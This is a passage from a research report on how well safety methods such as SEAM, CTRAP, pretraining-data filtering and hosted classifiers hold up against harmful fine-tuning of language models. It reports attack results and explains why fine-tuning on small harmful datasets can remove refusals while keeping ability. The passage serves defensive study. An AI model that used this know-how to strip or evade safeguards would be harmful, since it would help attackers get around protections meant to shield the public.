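| None | 5.0, 51.6% | 3.8, 50.9% |
| Mildest | 27.1, 51.9% | 11.7, 49.7% |
| Medium | 79.2, 49.1% | 0.0, 37.3% |
| Strongest | 77.5, 48.9% | 0.0, 26.6% |

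The strongest attack left the SEAM model too damaged to be useful, but the mildest narrowly succeeded by Wang and colleagues' standard, which counts a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 and its general accuracy exceeds 30%. Benign fine-tuning still worked, with accuracy of 17.3% on school maths compared with 18.8% for the ordinary model.

When a fifth of the training data was harmful and the rest was ordinary instructions, SEAM's harmfulness score reached only 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the ordinary model. SEAM's general accuracy stayed at 50.8%, so self-destruction can't explain the protection in that case. The protection probably came from the other parts of the loss, or from the ordinary data offsetting the harmful gradients.

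Other attempts to tie safety to ability have done poorly in independent tests. Zloczower and colleagues tested two of them, but not SEAM. With one, CTRAP, adversarial fine-tuning raised Zephyr-7B's harmfulness from 0.03 to 0.52 while its general score fell only from 0.57 to 0.50. The developer trains the conflict between gradients at or near the released weights, and it can weaken as the weights move. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM withstood an attack that also trained for benign performance, but they haven't tested it against attacks designed specifically to preserve the model's abilities, or on very large models.

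Overlap between safety and ability doesn't by itself stop an attacker from removing safety. Li and Kim classed most of a model's units as serving both, and Ponkshe and colleagues found no directions reserved for safety, yet fine-tuning such models on a small harmful dataset can remove refusals with little loss of ability. There may well be a nearby setting of the weights that keeps the ability and drops the refusals. A method that ties safety to ability would have to keep attackers from reaching any such setting, and no one has shown that a method does.

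A safeguard can resist fine-tuning even if removing it wouldn't damage the model's other abilities. Filtering hazardous biology out of the training data withstood fine-tuning for longer than any of the post-training methods tested alongside it, and it didn't depend on the threat of such damage. The argument for tying a safeguard to other abilities is stronger for refusals, because a model trained to refuse still has the ability that the attacker wants.

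### Using both kinds of protection

Separate components and tamper resistance protect against different people, so a developer who offers both hosted fine-tuning and public weights has reason to use both. On its own servers, the developer can run a classifier outside the customer's control and refit it when the model's hidden states change. For the public weights, it can filter the most dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data and add whatever tamper resistance doesn't reduce the model's abilities too much. Filtering the data would also help on the hosted service, because a request that got past the classifier would reach a model trained on less of that material.

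A classifier can also cover fraud, harassment and other harms that need no specialised knowledge, whereas filtering suits only a few narrow fields and can't remove knowledge that legitimate users need, such as much of computer security. Nobody has tested the full combination under fine-tuning. In the closest experiment, O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking, but both of those protections are inside the weights.
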